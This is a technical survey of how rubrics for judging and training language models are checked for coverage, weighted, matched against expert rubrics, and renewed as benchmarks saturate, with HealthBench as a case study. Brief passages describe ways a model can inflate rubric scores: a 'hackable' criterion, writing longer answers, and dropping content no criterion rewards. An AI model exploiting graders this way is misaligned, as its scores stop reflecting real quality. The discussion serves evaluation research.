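For the six tasks that had a reference rubric, a judge rated the learned rubric from 0 to 10 on how much of the reference it included and on how well it avoided unsuitable criteria. Revision raised the average rating for inclusion by 1.17 points and lowered the average rating for avoiding unsuitable criteria by 0.19. More than half of the total gain came from a single task, on health. A model also edited poor drafts with and without the rubrics. After three rounds of editing, the drafts met 3.4 more reference criteria than before without a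 rubric, 4.0 more with the first rubric and 4.3 more with the revised one.

Yoshida and colleagues tell the model which passages the expert commented on, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would find those passages using only the rubric. All the comments on research proposals came from one reviewer, so a rubric learned from them will include that person's preferences and leave out anything they didn't think worth mentioning.

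## How coverage is checked

A round of revision finds some missing criteria, but the developer still doesn't know how many are still missing. Researchers mainly estimate this by examining the rubric with methods from educational and psychological testing or by counting how many of an expert's criteria it contains.

### Content validity

An exam can't cover everything a student should know, so its designers have to check that the questions are a fair sample. Test theorists call this *content validity* and look for two properties. *Relevance* means that each question belongs in the exam, so a driving test shouldn't include a question about the history of the car. *Representativeness* means that the questions together cover the subject in the right proportions, which a driving test with 30 questions on parking and none on speed limits fails to do.

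The psychologist Samuel Messick named the corresponding threats. Psychologists call the ability or quality a test should measure the construct. A test suffers from *construct underrepresentation* when it leaves out part of the construct, and from *construct-irrelevant variance* when scores differ for reasons unrelated to it. The fever rubric underrepresents good advice because no criterion mentions the time between doses. A criterion that rewards headings would add irrelevant variance, because two answers with identical advice could get different scores.

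A reviewer can judge whether each criterion is relevant by reading it on its own, but needs a separate list of what a good answer should cover to judge whether the criteria are representative.

### Voting on what is essential

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, turn these ideas into measures that software can compute from a task and its rubric, before anyone scores an answer. For relevance they use the *content validity ratio*, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each of $N$ experts votes on whether a criterion is essential. If $n$ of them say yes, the ratio is

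$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}.$$

The content validity ratio runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when exactly half the panel votes "essential". Four "essential" votes out of five give (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6.

A small panel can reach a high ratio by luck. If five people voted by flipping coins, at least four would say "essential" 19% of the time. Lawshe therefore set a minimum ratio for each panel size. *Development of a survey form through Delphi study about adverse events* had 13 experts and required 10 votes to keep an item, a ratio of 0.54. *Design and psychometrics of the family caregivers burnout inventory of older adults* had ten experts and required a ratio of at least 0.62, which takes nine votes. With five voters, only a unanimous vote would be significant at the usual 5% level. Aich and colleagues are much more lenient, counting a criterion as "core" if its ratio is above 0. With five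 voters, that takes at least three votes, which coin flips would produce half the time.

Their experts are also simulated. GPT-5.5 reads the task, writes five one-line expert profiles and then votes once in the role of each. For a review of emergency heart care, the panel is a medical director, a paramedic who audits cases, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. The five votes come from one model with different prompts, so they are much less independent than the votes of five people. Aich and colleagues repeated some of their main measurements with three other models and got similar results, which suggests that the findings don't depend on GPT-5.5 but doesn't show that human experts would vote the same way.

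### Comparing intended and actual emphasis

For representativeness, five simulated experts separately read the task and propose objectives for a good answer. The method merges these into one list and gives each objective a share of the total importance. The experts then rate how well each criterion serves each objective, from 0 to 3. Combined with the criteria's weights, the ratings show how much of the rubric's emphasis each objective actually receives. If $W$ is the intended distribution of emphasis and $A$ the actual one, then

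$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \text{JSD}(W, A),$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Suppose a panel proposes three objectives for the fever question. Criterion A (warning signs) serves only the first objective, B (dose) and D (aspirin) serve only the second, C (fluids) serves only the third, and E (plain language) serves none. The table compares the fever rubric with two altered versions, one that removes criterion A and one that adds a 5-point criterion on the time between doses.

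| Objective | Intended | Fever rubric | Without A | With time between doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an emergency | 40% | 31% | 0% | 24% |
| Give medicine safely | 40% | 50% | 73% | 62% |
| Keep the child comfortable | 20% | 19% | 27% | 14% |
| **Representativeness** | | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The measure responds well when the rubric omits the warning signs. But the fever rubric scores 0.99 even though it lacks a criterion on the time between doses. Adding that criterion lowers the score, because the objective of safe medicine already gets more than its intended share. So the measure can detect a neglected objective but not a gap within an objective that other criteria serve. It also can't detect an objective that the panel didn't propose.

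### Weights on the wrong criteria

A rubric can contain the right criteria and still let an answer fail the most important one cheaply. Aich and colleagues measure this with *failure score retention*, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting everything else. When all weights are positive, this is

$$1 - \min_{i \in \text{core}} \frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

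If A, B and D are the core of the fever rubric, failing D lowers the score least of the three. An answer that fails only D still scores 14/17, or 0.82, although it never warns the parent against aspirin.

Across 60 expert-written rubrics, the average was 0.95. This high average partly reflects the rubrics' length. A response that fails only one of 20 equally weighted core criteria will always score 0.95, even if the weights are sensible. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing rubrics with similar numbers of criteria.

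Another measure checks whether the weights rank the criteria in the same order as the panel's votes. The 60 rubrics come from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as reports, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 12 of them, the panel gave every criterion the same ratio, so there was no order to compare. In 10 of the other 48, the correlation between weights and votes was negative, meaning that less essential criteria tended to earn more points. The paper includes an extreme, invented example in which a memo must recommend whether to freeze a project. The rubric gives 5 points each for the file name, the headings and one reported figure, but only 1 point for the right recommendation, so a memo with the wrong recommendation could score 15/16.

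Aich and colleagues say that the 10 rubrics weight their criteria "backwards". But the result shows only that human experts and GPT-5.5 disagree, and GPT-5.5 could be wrong. Five votes per criterion also produce many ties and some noise, so a few of the negative correlations may mean little. The average correlation was 0.20, so the experts' weights tended to follow the votes, though weakly. Asking human specialists to review those 10 rubrics would be an inexpensive way to find out how many really are weighted backwards.

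### Nine ways a rubric can fail

A developer can't tell from a low score on one of these measures what to repair. Aich and colleagues therefore also provide a list of nine kinds of rubric failure, the RubrIc Failure Taxonomy, or RIFT (an earlier version had eight). Three experts first criticised rubrics without using preset categories. GPT-5.2 grouped their comments into possible kinds of failure, and the experts corrected the list and tried it on more rubrics. They stopped after four rounds and 85 rubrics, when new rubrics no longer led to significant changes in the list. The examples below are invented.

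| Failure | Example for the fever question |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Gives sufficiently detailed advice" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Gives the correct dose", without stating the dose |
| Non-atomic | "Advises fluids, rest and light clothing" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion on when to seek help |
| Rigid | "Presents the warning signs in a table" |
| Redundant criteria | "Advises fluids" and "Says to keep the child hydrated" |
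| Hackability | "Uses the word 'emergency' at least three times" |
| Misaligned | "Explains how the immune system raises body temperature" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for plain language and 1 for warning signs |

Only "missing criteria" is about gaps, and it covers just the requirements the prompt states or implies. A reviewer applying it to the parent's question would have to decide whether a question about fever implies a need to know how long to wait between doses.

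### Damaging rubrics on purpose

To test whether the measures can tell these failures apart, Aich and colleagues introduced the failures into the 60 expert rubrics. They used a simple program to delete criteria and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite them for the other failures. For each of eight failures, they damaged half the criteria in every rubric, which gave 480 damaged rubrics. They made 240 more by repeating this on 15 of the rubrics, once with a quarter of the criteria damaged and once with three-quarters, for a total of 720. They tested miscalibrated weighting separately.

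A simple statistical classifier then predicted which failure each of the 480 half-damaged rubrics had, based on how 17 measures had changed. It was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Most of its mistakes confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, or misaligned rubrics with rigid ones. Counting either member of these pairs as correct raises accuracy to 89.4%. With miscalibrated weighting as a ninth possible failure, accuracy was 72.0%.

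Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the failure after reading the task and the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time. This comparison favours the classifier, which knew how each measure had changed from the undamaged original, while Claude had no original to compare against. Claude also had to recognise 60 undamaged rubrics among the damaged ones, and called only 18% of those 60 healthy. Some of the faults it reported in the rest may have been real, since the "undamaged" rubrics were the experts' originals and could have had flaws of their own.

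The results for missing criteria matter most for coverage, and they are much weaker than the overall accuracy suggests. Deleting half the criteria had no significant effect on the average content validity ratio, because the remaining criteria were as essential as before. Representativeness fell by only 0.38 standard deviations, the same amount as when criteria became rigid or hackable. The other significant changes were all in the number of criteria, which dropped by about seven, so the classifier could detect the deletions largely by counting. A developer with a new rubric of eight criteria can't detect missing criteria this way, because there is no original with 15 to compare it with. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that using their method on new rubrics would require norms from many other rubrics.

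A bad edit can also improve a rubric's scores on these measures. Merging pairs of criteria raised the rubrics' average relevance to the objectives by 1.5 standard deviations, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. A developer who trained a rubric generator to maximise this average would probably get merged criteria that judges can't apply consistently.

### Recall against an expert rubric

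When an expert rubric exists for the same task, researchers can use it as the reference for judging a new rubric. *Recall* is the share of the reference rubric's criteria that match at least one criterion in the new rubric. *Precision* is the share of the new rubric's criteria that match at least one in the reference. If a draft contains criteria A, B and E of the fever rubric and one about headings, its recall is 3/5 and its precision is 3/4. On RubricBench, models' recall of the human criteria ranged from 26% to 54%.

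This differs from the "coverage score" in ResearcherBench, the set of 65 research questions that Rao and Callison-Burch used to compare judges. That score is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, so it measures the answer, on the assumption that the rubric is complete.

Writing more criteria can easily raise recall, so recall means little without precision or a limit on rubric length. Yoshida and colleagues' revised rubrics, for example, had higher recall but slightly lower precision.

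### The coverage-selection gap

A draft rubric can miss an expert's criterion because the model never generated it or because a later step removed it. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) separates these causes. Its tasks come from legal due diligence, lawyers' examination of a company's contracts, accounts and other records before a deal. One task is to write a memo about a vendor from eight documents. Its reference rubric has 73 criteria, including one that requires the summary to state a total contract value of $43.2 million.

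The method searches the documents in several ways. One search goes through the contracts clause by clause for obligations that the memo should mention. Another follows each company or person across documents to find contradictions. A third starts from facts in the documents and checks whether the memo should reflect them. The model also proposes criteria freely in four separate runs, and a final step adds missing figures and clause references to existing criteria. Such searches can find, for example, that a narrative mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million while a schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. The resulting criterion would require the memo to point out the discrepancy.

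On four test tasks, this produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which matched 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. That is too many criteria to score a memo against, so the method ranks the candidates without access to the reference rubric and keeps the top ones. The table compares this ranking with a selection that uses the reference to pick whichever candidate adds the most new matches. That selection is impossible in practice, but it shows how much a better choice from the same pool could achieve.

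| Criteria kept | Recall, ranked without the reference | Recall, chosen with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

At 60 criteria, the gap is 52.7 points. The experts' rubrics for these tasks are about that long, but expert rubrics in four other benchmarks that Tkachenko and colleagues used averaged between 7 and 31 criteria. With 30 criteria, the ranking recovers less than a quarter of what the experts asked for.

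Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that selecting criteria is now a bigger obstacle than generating them, but their ranking method may cause much of the problem. It scores each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours, so it favours criteria that the pool repeats in slightly different words. The top 60 can easily contain ten versions of the same requirement. Auto-Rubric's coding rate favours criteria that differ from one another, so using it might partly reduce the problem.

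A simpler baseline supports this suspicion. The same model, asked once for a complete rubric, matched about 78% of the experts' criteria, while the ranked list reached only 72% with 200 criteria. The paper doesn't give the length of the rubrics from single requests, but one request is unlikely to have produced 200 criteria. A developer who needs a rubric of ordinary length may well do better with one request than with the large pool and this ranking.

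The findings about search look more useful. Adding the search for obligations raised recall by 10 points, following companies and people across documents raised it by 9, and starting from facts raised it by 6. Generating more criteria with the existing searches added at most 1.5 points. This fits the earlier finding that sampling more drafts from the same instruction barely helps, and suggests that it is better to give the model a different way to search the material.

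All of these numbers come from four test tasks, two of which are industry summaries. The gap appeared on all four, but this is little evidence that it would appear in medicine or ordinary chat, where there may be no documents to search. GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched, and no person checked its decisions. It may have been too lenient. The reference rubrics average 62 criteria, so the ten best candidates, with 44.5% recall, matched about 28 of them, or nearly three each. A criterion with a single requirement would rarely match three criteria in a well-made rubric, so either the candidates bundled requirements, the experts' criteria overlapped, or GPT-5.6 Sol accepted loose matches.

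### What counts as a match

Suppose a reference criterion requires an answer to state that a dose of paracetamol is 10 to 15 mg per kilogram, and the draft criterion is "States the dose of paracetamol". Both are about the dose, but an answer that gives a dangerous dose could meet the draft criterion.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, counted matches both ways for finance questions. Under the loose definition, two criteria match if they ask for the same thing. Under the strict one, they must also expect the same value. The researchers also ranked eight models' answers to each question under the generated rubric and under the expert rubric, and measured how well the rankings agreed. These are some of the results on BigFinanceBench, which has 50 questions:

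| Method | Recall, loose | Recall, strict | Agreement of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qworld | 91.8% | 24.1% | 0.42 |
| EvalAgent | 89.9% | 24.2% | 0.49 |
| FinAutoRubric | 77.7% | 60.8% | 0.62 |
| TICK | 74.1% | 20.5% | 0.52 |
| One direct request | 65.1% | 32.5% | 0.49 |

Qworld, which generates many scenarios and perspectives for each question, has the highest loose recall but the lowest agreement with the experts' rankings. It also had the lowest agreement on two other finance benchmarks. A long list of topics will include most of what an expert mentions, but it can't distinguish a correct figure from a plausible wrong one. In FinAutoRubric, agents look up or calculate the expected values and check them against sources, which probably explains why it leads on strict recall. FinAutoRubric's lead over TICK in ranking agreement is less certain, since the 95% interval for the difference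 just includes zero.

The definition of a match makes a similar difference in medicine. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. F1, which combines recall and precision into one number, was about 0.5 in the main comparison, where a model rated how similar the criteria were. It fell to as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. A recall figure therefore can't be interpreted without the matching rule, and figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

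### Errors and extra demands in the reference

Measuring recall also means treating the expert rubric as correct. Lee and colleagues found errors in three of 45 expert rubrics from published finance benchmarks. A rubric for the restaurant chain Shake Shack, for instance, included two kinds of expense in a profit measure that excludes both. Another stated that revenue fell in two parts of Intel's business in 2024, although it rose in both. A generated rubric with the right facts would not match these criteria, which would lower its strict recall.

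Expert rubrics can also include unnecessary criteria. Three financial analysts compared the expert and FinAutoRubric rubrics for the same 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would rather grade with. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert one in 21, with 7 ties. Their preference was strongest on FrontierFinance, where they chose the generated rubric 42 times out of 45, even though FinAutoRubric had its lowest strict recall there, 40.7%. The analysts objected that the expert rubrics for FrontierFinance reward facts that aren't needed to answer the question. If they are right, much of the 59% that FinAutoRubric missed didn't belong in the rubrics.

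The analysts worked in-house for the FinAutoRubric project, so they may share its ideas about good grading. They also disagreed about what a rubric should contain. One wanted points for every step of a calculation, while another complained that such points reward answers that never reach a usable result. A recall figure therefore depends on which analyst wrote the reference.

### Editing answers to compare rubrics

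Skalnes and colleagues check a generated rubric against one written by physicians without matching their criteria. They have a model edit an answer as little as possible so that it meets every criterion in the generated rubric, then score the edited answer with the physicians' rubric. If the generated rubric captures what the physicians care about, the edited answer should score higher than the original.

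Editing answers to satisfy model-written rubrics mostly did not make them meet the physicians' criteria they had failed before. When answers by GPT-5.6-Terra were edited to satisfy Claude Opus 5's rubrics, they met 11% of those criteria. For rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not significantly above zero. Conventional measures had missed this difference, rating all three rubric generators as mediocre and finding few significant differences between them.

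Making answers worse had a much larger effect. When the model edited answers to fail every generated criterion, they also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously met. Some of this is unsurprising, because the edits cut the answers to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer missing most of its content will fail almost any rubric. But the pattern also appeared, though more weakly, when the model edited the answer for one criterion at a time, which shortened it by only 8%. About half of the edits that made an answer fail a generated criterion also made it fail one of the physicians' criteria it had met. Of the edits that made an answer meet a generated criterion it had failed, 82% to 87% didn't make it meet any of the physicians' criteria it had failed.

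So these rubrics seem better for detecting that an answer has got worse than for finding ways to improve a good one. The generated criteria that a strong model fails may often be ones that no patient needs. But the physicians may also have left out things that matter, in which case an edit could improve the answer without raising its score on their rubric. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it uses the physicians' rubric as the standard.

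### Omissions that the checks share

Recall measures only how many of the reference's criteria a draft includes, so it misses anything the reference omits. If the fever rubric were the reference, a draft with the same five criteria would have perfect recall, although both lack a criterion on the time between doses. A better draft that added this criterion would have lower precision, because nothing in the reference matches it.

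A panel doesn't need a reference, so it could find such an omission if one of its members mentioned the time between doses. But a model drafts the panel's list of objectives, so the list can have the same gaps as a model-written rubric. The panel also works from the task alone, so it could miss an *implicit need*, something the user expects but doesn't state.

The due diligence study gives a rough idea of how often two lists share omissions. On two of its tasks, the single request missed 17.1% of the experts' criteria and the multi-search pool missed 10.5%. If the misses were independent, about 1.8% of the criteria would have been missing from both lists. The actual figure was 6.6%, between three and four times as high. This is unsurprising, since the same model produced both lists and some criteria are hard to guess, but a developer can't take two lists' agreement as evidence that little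 is missing.

Agreement between judges cannot replace a coverage check either. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of producing general rubrics on their structure, scoring consistency, fit with human preferences and resistance to manipulation. None was best on every measure, and the rubrics on which judges agreed most were not the hardest to exploit. For example, several judges might all give high marks for being "helpful, factual, and clear" to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return period when the shop allows only 30 days. Their agreement would not reveal that the rubric lacks a criterion for checking answers against the shop's policy.

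Criteria that match nothing in the reference may be the most useful output of a recall check. Some are valid criteria that the reference lacks, though researchers usually count them as errors. An expert could pick out the good ones and add them to the reference, which is much easier than thinking of what is missing. Completeness probing provides similar candidates, drawn from the flaws in an answer that should have been excellent. Neither method can show that a rubric is complete, since the expert still sees only what some model proposed.

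## Why fixed criteria stop separating strong answers, and how benchmarks renew them

Even a rubric with good coverage becomes less useful as models improve, because more answers meet each criterion and eventually the scores no longer separate better answers from worse ones.

### When every answer scores 17/17

Suppose a policy has trained on the fever rubric until every answer it samples meets A to E. All five criteria are now saturated, and each answer scores 17/17. Two models that reach this level tie on a benchmark, even if only one tells parents how long to wait between doses.

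In training, every reward now equals the group's mean, so the numerator of the GRPO advantage is 0 for each answer. The standard deviation in the denominator is also 0, but training software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the rubric provides no signal for updating the policy.

Now replace C, the 3-point criterion on fluids, with a harder one worth the same: "Says to wait at least four hours between doses of paracetamol". Suppose one of four sampled answers meets it:

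| Answers | Old score | Old advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that gives the time between doses | 17/17 | 0 | 17/17 | +1.73 |
| Three that don't | 17/17 | 0 | 14/17 | −0.58 |

With the new criterion, the policy can learn again. It makes no difference whether the criterion is worth 1 point or 5, because it is the only one that varies and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. Keeping C and adding the new criterion as a sixth gives the same advantages as replacing C. It is also safer in training, because without C the policy could stop mentioning fluids and lose no reward.

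The same division magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose that, with the original rubric, the judge wrongly marks one of four perfect answers as not using plain language. That answer scores 16/17 and gets an advantage of −1.73, while the others get +0.58. A mistake about a 1-point criterion therefore affects the policy as much as a real omission would. More of a rubric's signal comes from such mistakes as it gets closer to saturation.

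A rubric's *headroom* is its remaining capacity to distinguish between the answers of stronger future models. A criterion that no current answer meets doesn't distinguish between today's answers, but it may provide headroom. It may also be wrong or unreasonable, in which case better models will keep failing it.

### Errors among the best answers

A rubric can misrank the best answers long before they all get the same score. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these errors matter far more in training than errors in ranking poor answers.

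The analysis starts from the usual aim of reinforcement learning, raising the average reward without moving the policy too far from the original model. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Most of the increase in probability therefore goes to the answers with the highest rewards.

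Imagine lining up the original model's answers from worst to best, once by rubric score and once by true quality, with positions from 0 to 1. Let $q(u)$ be the true position of the answer that the rubric places at $u$. After training, the average true position is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

This is also how often the trained policy's answers beat the original model's. The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ grows exponentially with how highly the rubric ranks an answer, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the top tenth of answers get 63% of the weight and the bottom half get less than 1%.

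With a perfect ranking, training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the average from 0.50 to 0.90. If the rubric ranks the bottom half in reverse order, the average drops by only 0.002. If it reverses the top half, the average drops to 0.60. Training harder, with a lower $\beta$, makes this worse. With the top half reversed, the average is 0.63 at $\beta = 0.2$ and falls back toward 0.50 as $\beta$ approaches 0, even though the policy's rubric score keeps rising. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a rubric that correctly ranks only the top 10% of answers soon comes close to the best possible result.

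The theorem covers rubrics that rank answers in the wrong order, but a saturated rubric gives different answers the same score. If a rubric gave the whole top half the same score and ranked it above the rest, harder training could raise average quality only toward 0.75. Training on a saturated rubric therefore stops improving answers, but a misleading rubric can make them worse. The theorem also assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, which is false if, for example, the judge prefers longer answers.

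### Criteria from pairs of strong answers

To rank excellent answers correctly, a developer needs examples of them, but a policy that still needs training rarely writes any. Zhang and colleagues therefore use answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 drafts a rubric from the prompt, and the judge scores a pool of answers with it. GPT-4.1 then looks for differences between the two highest-scoring answers and turns them into new or revised criteria. The judge rescores the pool with the updated rubric, and the process repeats. RubricHub later used a similar comparison to add harder criteria.

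In one medical example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms received the same score. GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging, such as a CT scan with contrast, to confirm the diagnosis. Only one of the two answers met this criterion.

The researchers compared "good" pairs, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with "great" pairs, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tried a varied pool of 16 answers per prompt from several leading models. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics. The win rates are how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model.

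| Rubrics | General, win rate | Finance, win rate | Health, win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted from the prompt | 31.3% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one good pair | 33.5% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one great pair | 36.8% | 42.2% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four great pairs | 38.7% | 48.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Revised with four great pairs from the varied pool | 39.7% | 49.6% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

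Great pairs gave better results than good pairs in every column. Variety helped less, and with 1,000 test prompts, its 1-point gain on general questions could be chance. On general and health questions, rubrics were worth using only after revision, because a policy trained on the unrevised drafts won less often than one that imitated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the wins, so the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The researchers used the same model for both so that differences between annotator and evaluator wouldn't obscure the effect of the rubrics. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, and training with the best rubrics instead of the drafts raised the score there by 5 points.

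A direct test of the rubrics partly supports the theory. On pairs of strong answers, the draft rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and rubrics revised with four great pairs agreed 49.2% of the time. On pairs of weak answers, agreement rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. But the varied pool produced a better policy than Gemini's answers alone despite slightly lower agreement on strong answers (47.9%), so accuracy on strong answers can't be the whole explanation. Even the best rubrics tied or disagreed with GPT-4.1 on about half of the strong pairs.

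In longer training runs on health and finance questions, policies trained on the draft rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained on rubrics revised with four great pairs from the varied pool also got worse, but much later.

As with RubricHub's harder criteria, the differences this method finds may not matter to users. For example, a criterion about writing down the child's temperature every hour could break a tie between two answers without helping any parent.

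### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI's model scores on HealthBench show that benchmarks lose headroom at different rates. OpenAI released two subsets with the original benchmark in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only the shared criteria. In April 2026 OpenAI added a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians.

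The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each half compares an older model with a newer one from the same document, using length-adjusted scores from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Gain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 94.6 | 95.5 | +0.9 | 95.6 | 95.5 | −0.1 |
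| HealthBench | 49.6 | 55.0 | +5.4 | 56.5 | 58.3 | +1.8 |
| Hard | 20.2 | 31.4 | +11.2 | 31.5 | 36.6 | +5.1 |
| Professional | 32.9 | 54.0 | +21.1 | 51.8 | 64.7 | +12.9 |

HealthBench Consensus is saturated, since every model meets nearly all of its criteria. On the full HealthBench, OpenAI believes the best models are "approaching a noise ceiling", even though the top score is 42 points below the maximum. That is plausible, because the judge's errors and flaws in the physicians' rubrics could leave an excellent answer far below 100. Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is, but continued gains on HealthBench Hard suggest that better answers could still earn some of the remaining points.

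OpenAI now recommends Professional for measuring progress. In its internal testing, gains on Professional predicted gains on other held-out evaluations much better than gains on the older versions did, but the company gives no figures.

The successor, Professional, is harder partly because it deliberately includes difficult conversations at about 3.5 times their natural rate. About a third of its conversations come from red teaming, in which people try to make a model fail. At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and physicians' own answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 only five months later, so Professional may also soon stop separating strong models.

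OpenAI also now adjusts scores for answer length. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria that reward including particular content, so a model can raise its score by writing more. OpenAI estimated this effect by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. On HealthBench, an answer now loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains 2.99 points for every 500 below.

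Adjusting scores for answer length changes which model looks better on HealthBench. GPT-5.5 averages 2,313 characters per answer and GPT-6 Astra 1,760. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scores 58.4 and Astra, the newer model, scores 56.9. On HealthBench Professional, Astra leads by 11 points even without the adjustment, so its improvement there is much more convincing.

Developers can also respond to saturation by writing new prompts. After models had nearly saturated its standard safety tests, OpenAI introduced a set built from difficult conversations with real users, in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally. It warns that scores on these harder prompts don't represent average use. OpenAI has also retired two tests of whether instructions hidden in outside content can mislead a model, because recent models had saturated them.

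### Choosing yes/no criteria for each question

Some criteria fail to separate answers because they don't apply to the question. For example, all sensible answers to a question about sleep will get the same verdict on a criterion about cholesterol. If a benchmark uses one long list of criteria for all its questions, many of the verdicts won't help separate answers.

In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) describe a remedy they developed with colleagues at Google. The team started with criteria that raters graded on scales, for questions about conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, and split them into many narrower yes/no criteria. Raters agreed with each other significantly more on the yes/no version, but the longer list took too long to complete. The team therefore had Gemini 1.5 Pro classify each criterion as relevant or irrelevant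 to the question and answer, and kept only those classified as relevant.

Filtering cut the raters' time by more than half, which made the yes/no criteria faster to use than the original scales. Agreement between raters stayed high. Gemini's decisions about relevance matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time. Despite these errors, its selections produced about the same agreement between raters and the same trends in scores as selections based on the experts' decisions.

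The yes/no criteria also detected differences that the scales missed. For 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or severe obesity, a model answered health questions twice, once with the person's full data and once without the most important measurements. An automated judge using yes/no criteria consistently scored the answers based on full data higher. With the scales, the difference was smaller, and sometimes the answers based on incomplete data scored higher.

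Giving the filter access to the answer can cause two problems. If an answer to the fever question never mentions aspirin, the model might remove the aspirin criterion as irrelevant, so the answer would lose nothing for the omission. The model could also keep different criteria for two answers to the same question, which would make their scores hard to compare. Selecting criteria from the question alone, and using the same ones for every answer, would avoid both problems.

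Filtering removes criteria that don't apply, but if every answer meets the ones that remain, someone still has to write harder ones to tell the answers apart.

### Freezing a version

Every new criterion makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 17/17 on the original fever rubric and its successor scores 14/17 on a harder version, the successor may be better, worse or the same.

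Benchmark developers can at least make sure that each version stays fixed. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called RULERS. A model converts a human-written rubric into a checklist once, with descriptions of each score and rules about the evidence a judge must cite. The software then stores the checklist with a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it. The judge uses the same checklist for every answer instead of reinterpreting the original rubric each time.

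When Hong and colleagues removed this step, agreement with human scores fell by 0.02 to 0.07 on each of four sets of texts, including student essays and summaries. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The standard errors are as large as 0.045, so no single drop is conclusive, but agreement fell on all four sets.

The researchers also reordered or paraphrased the criteria without changing what they required. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable under RULERS but tended to shift more when the judge worked directly from the rubric. So even rewording or reordering criteria can change scores, and the edited rubric should get a new version number.

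Hong and colleagues note that if the original rubric is vague or incomplete, the locked version may be too.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that the same answers can score very differently under two judges, so the judge needs a version number, just as the rubric does. A developer who replaced the judge between two releases could easily mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

Incorrect test settings and ambiguous model names can also make score comparisons misleading. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the original tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 54.0 on HealthBench Professional in the August document and 60.5 in the September one. Two versions of that model were in use at the time, and the September table doesn't show which one it covers.

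### Rescoring stored answers

The most direct way to compare two versions of a rubric is to keep the old model's answers and score them again with the new version. The answers haven't changed, so any change in their score comes from the rubric or the judge. The difference between two models' scores under the same version and judge shows how much better one model is.

A hypothetical benchmark has 40 equally weighted criteria. Version 2 keeps 20 and replaces the other 20, which were nearly saturated, with harder ones.

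| | 20 kept | 20 dropped | 20 new | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 90% | 35% | 80% | 52.5% |
| New model | 80% | 96% | 50% | 88% | 65% |

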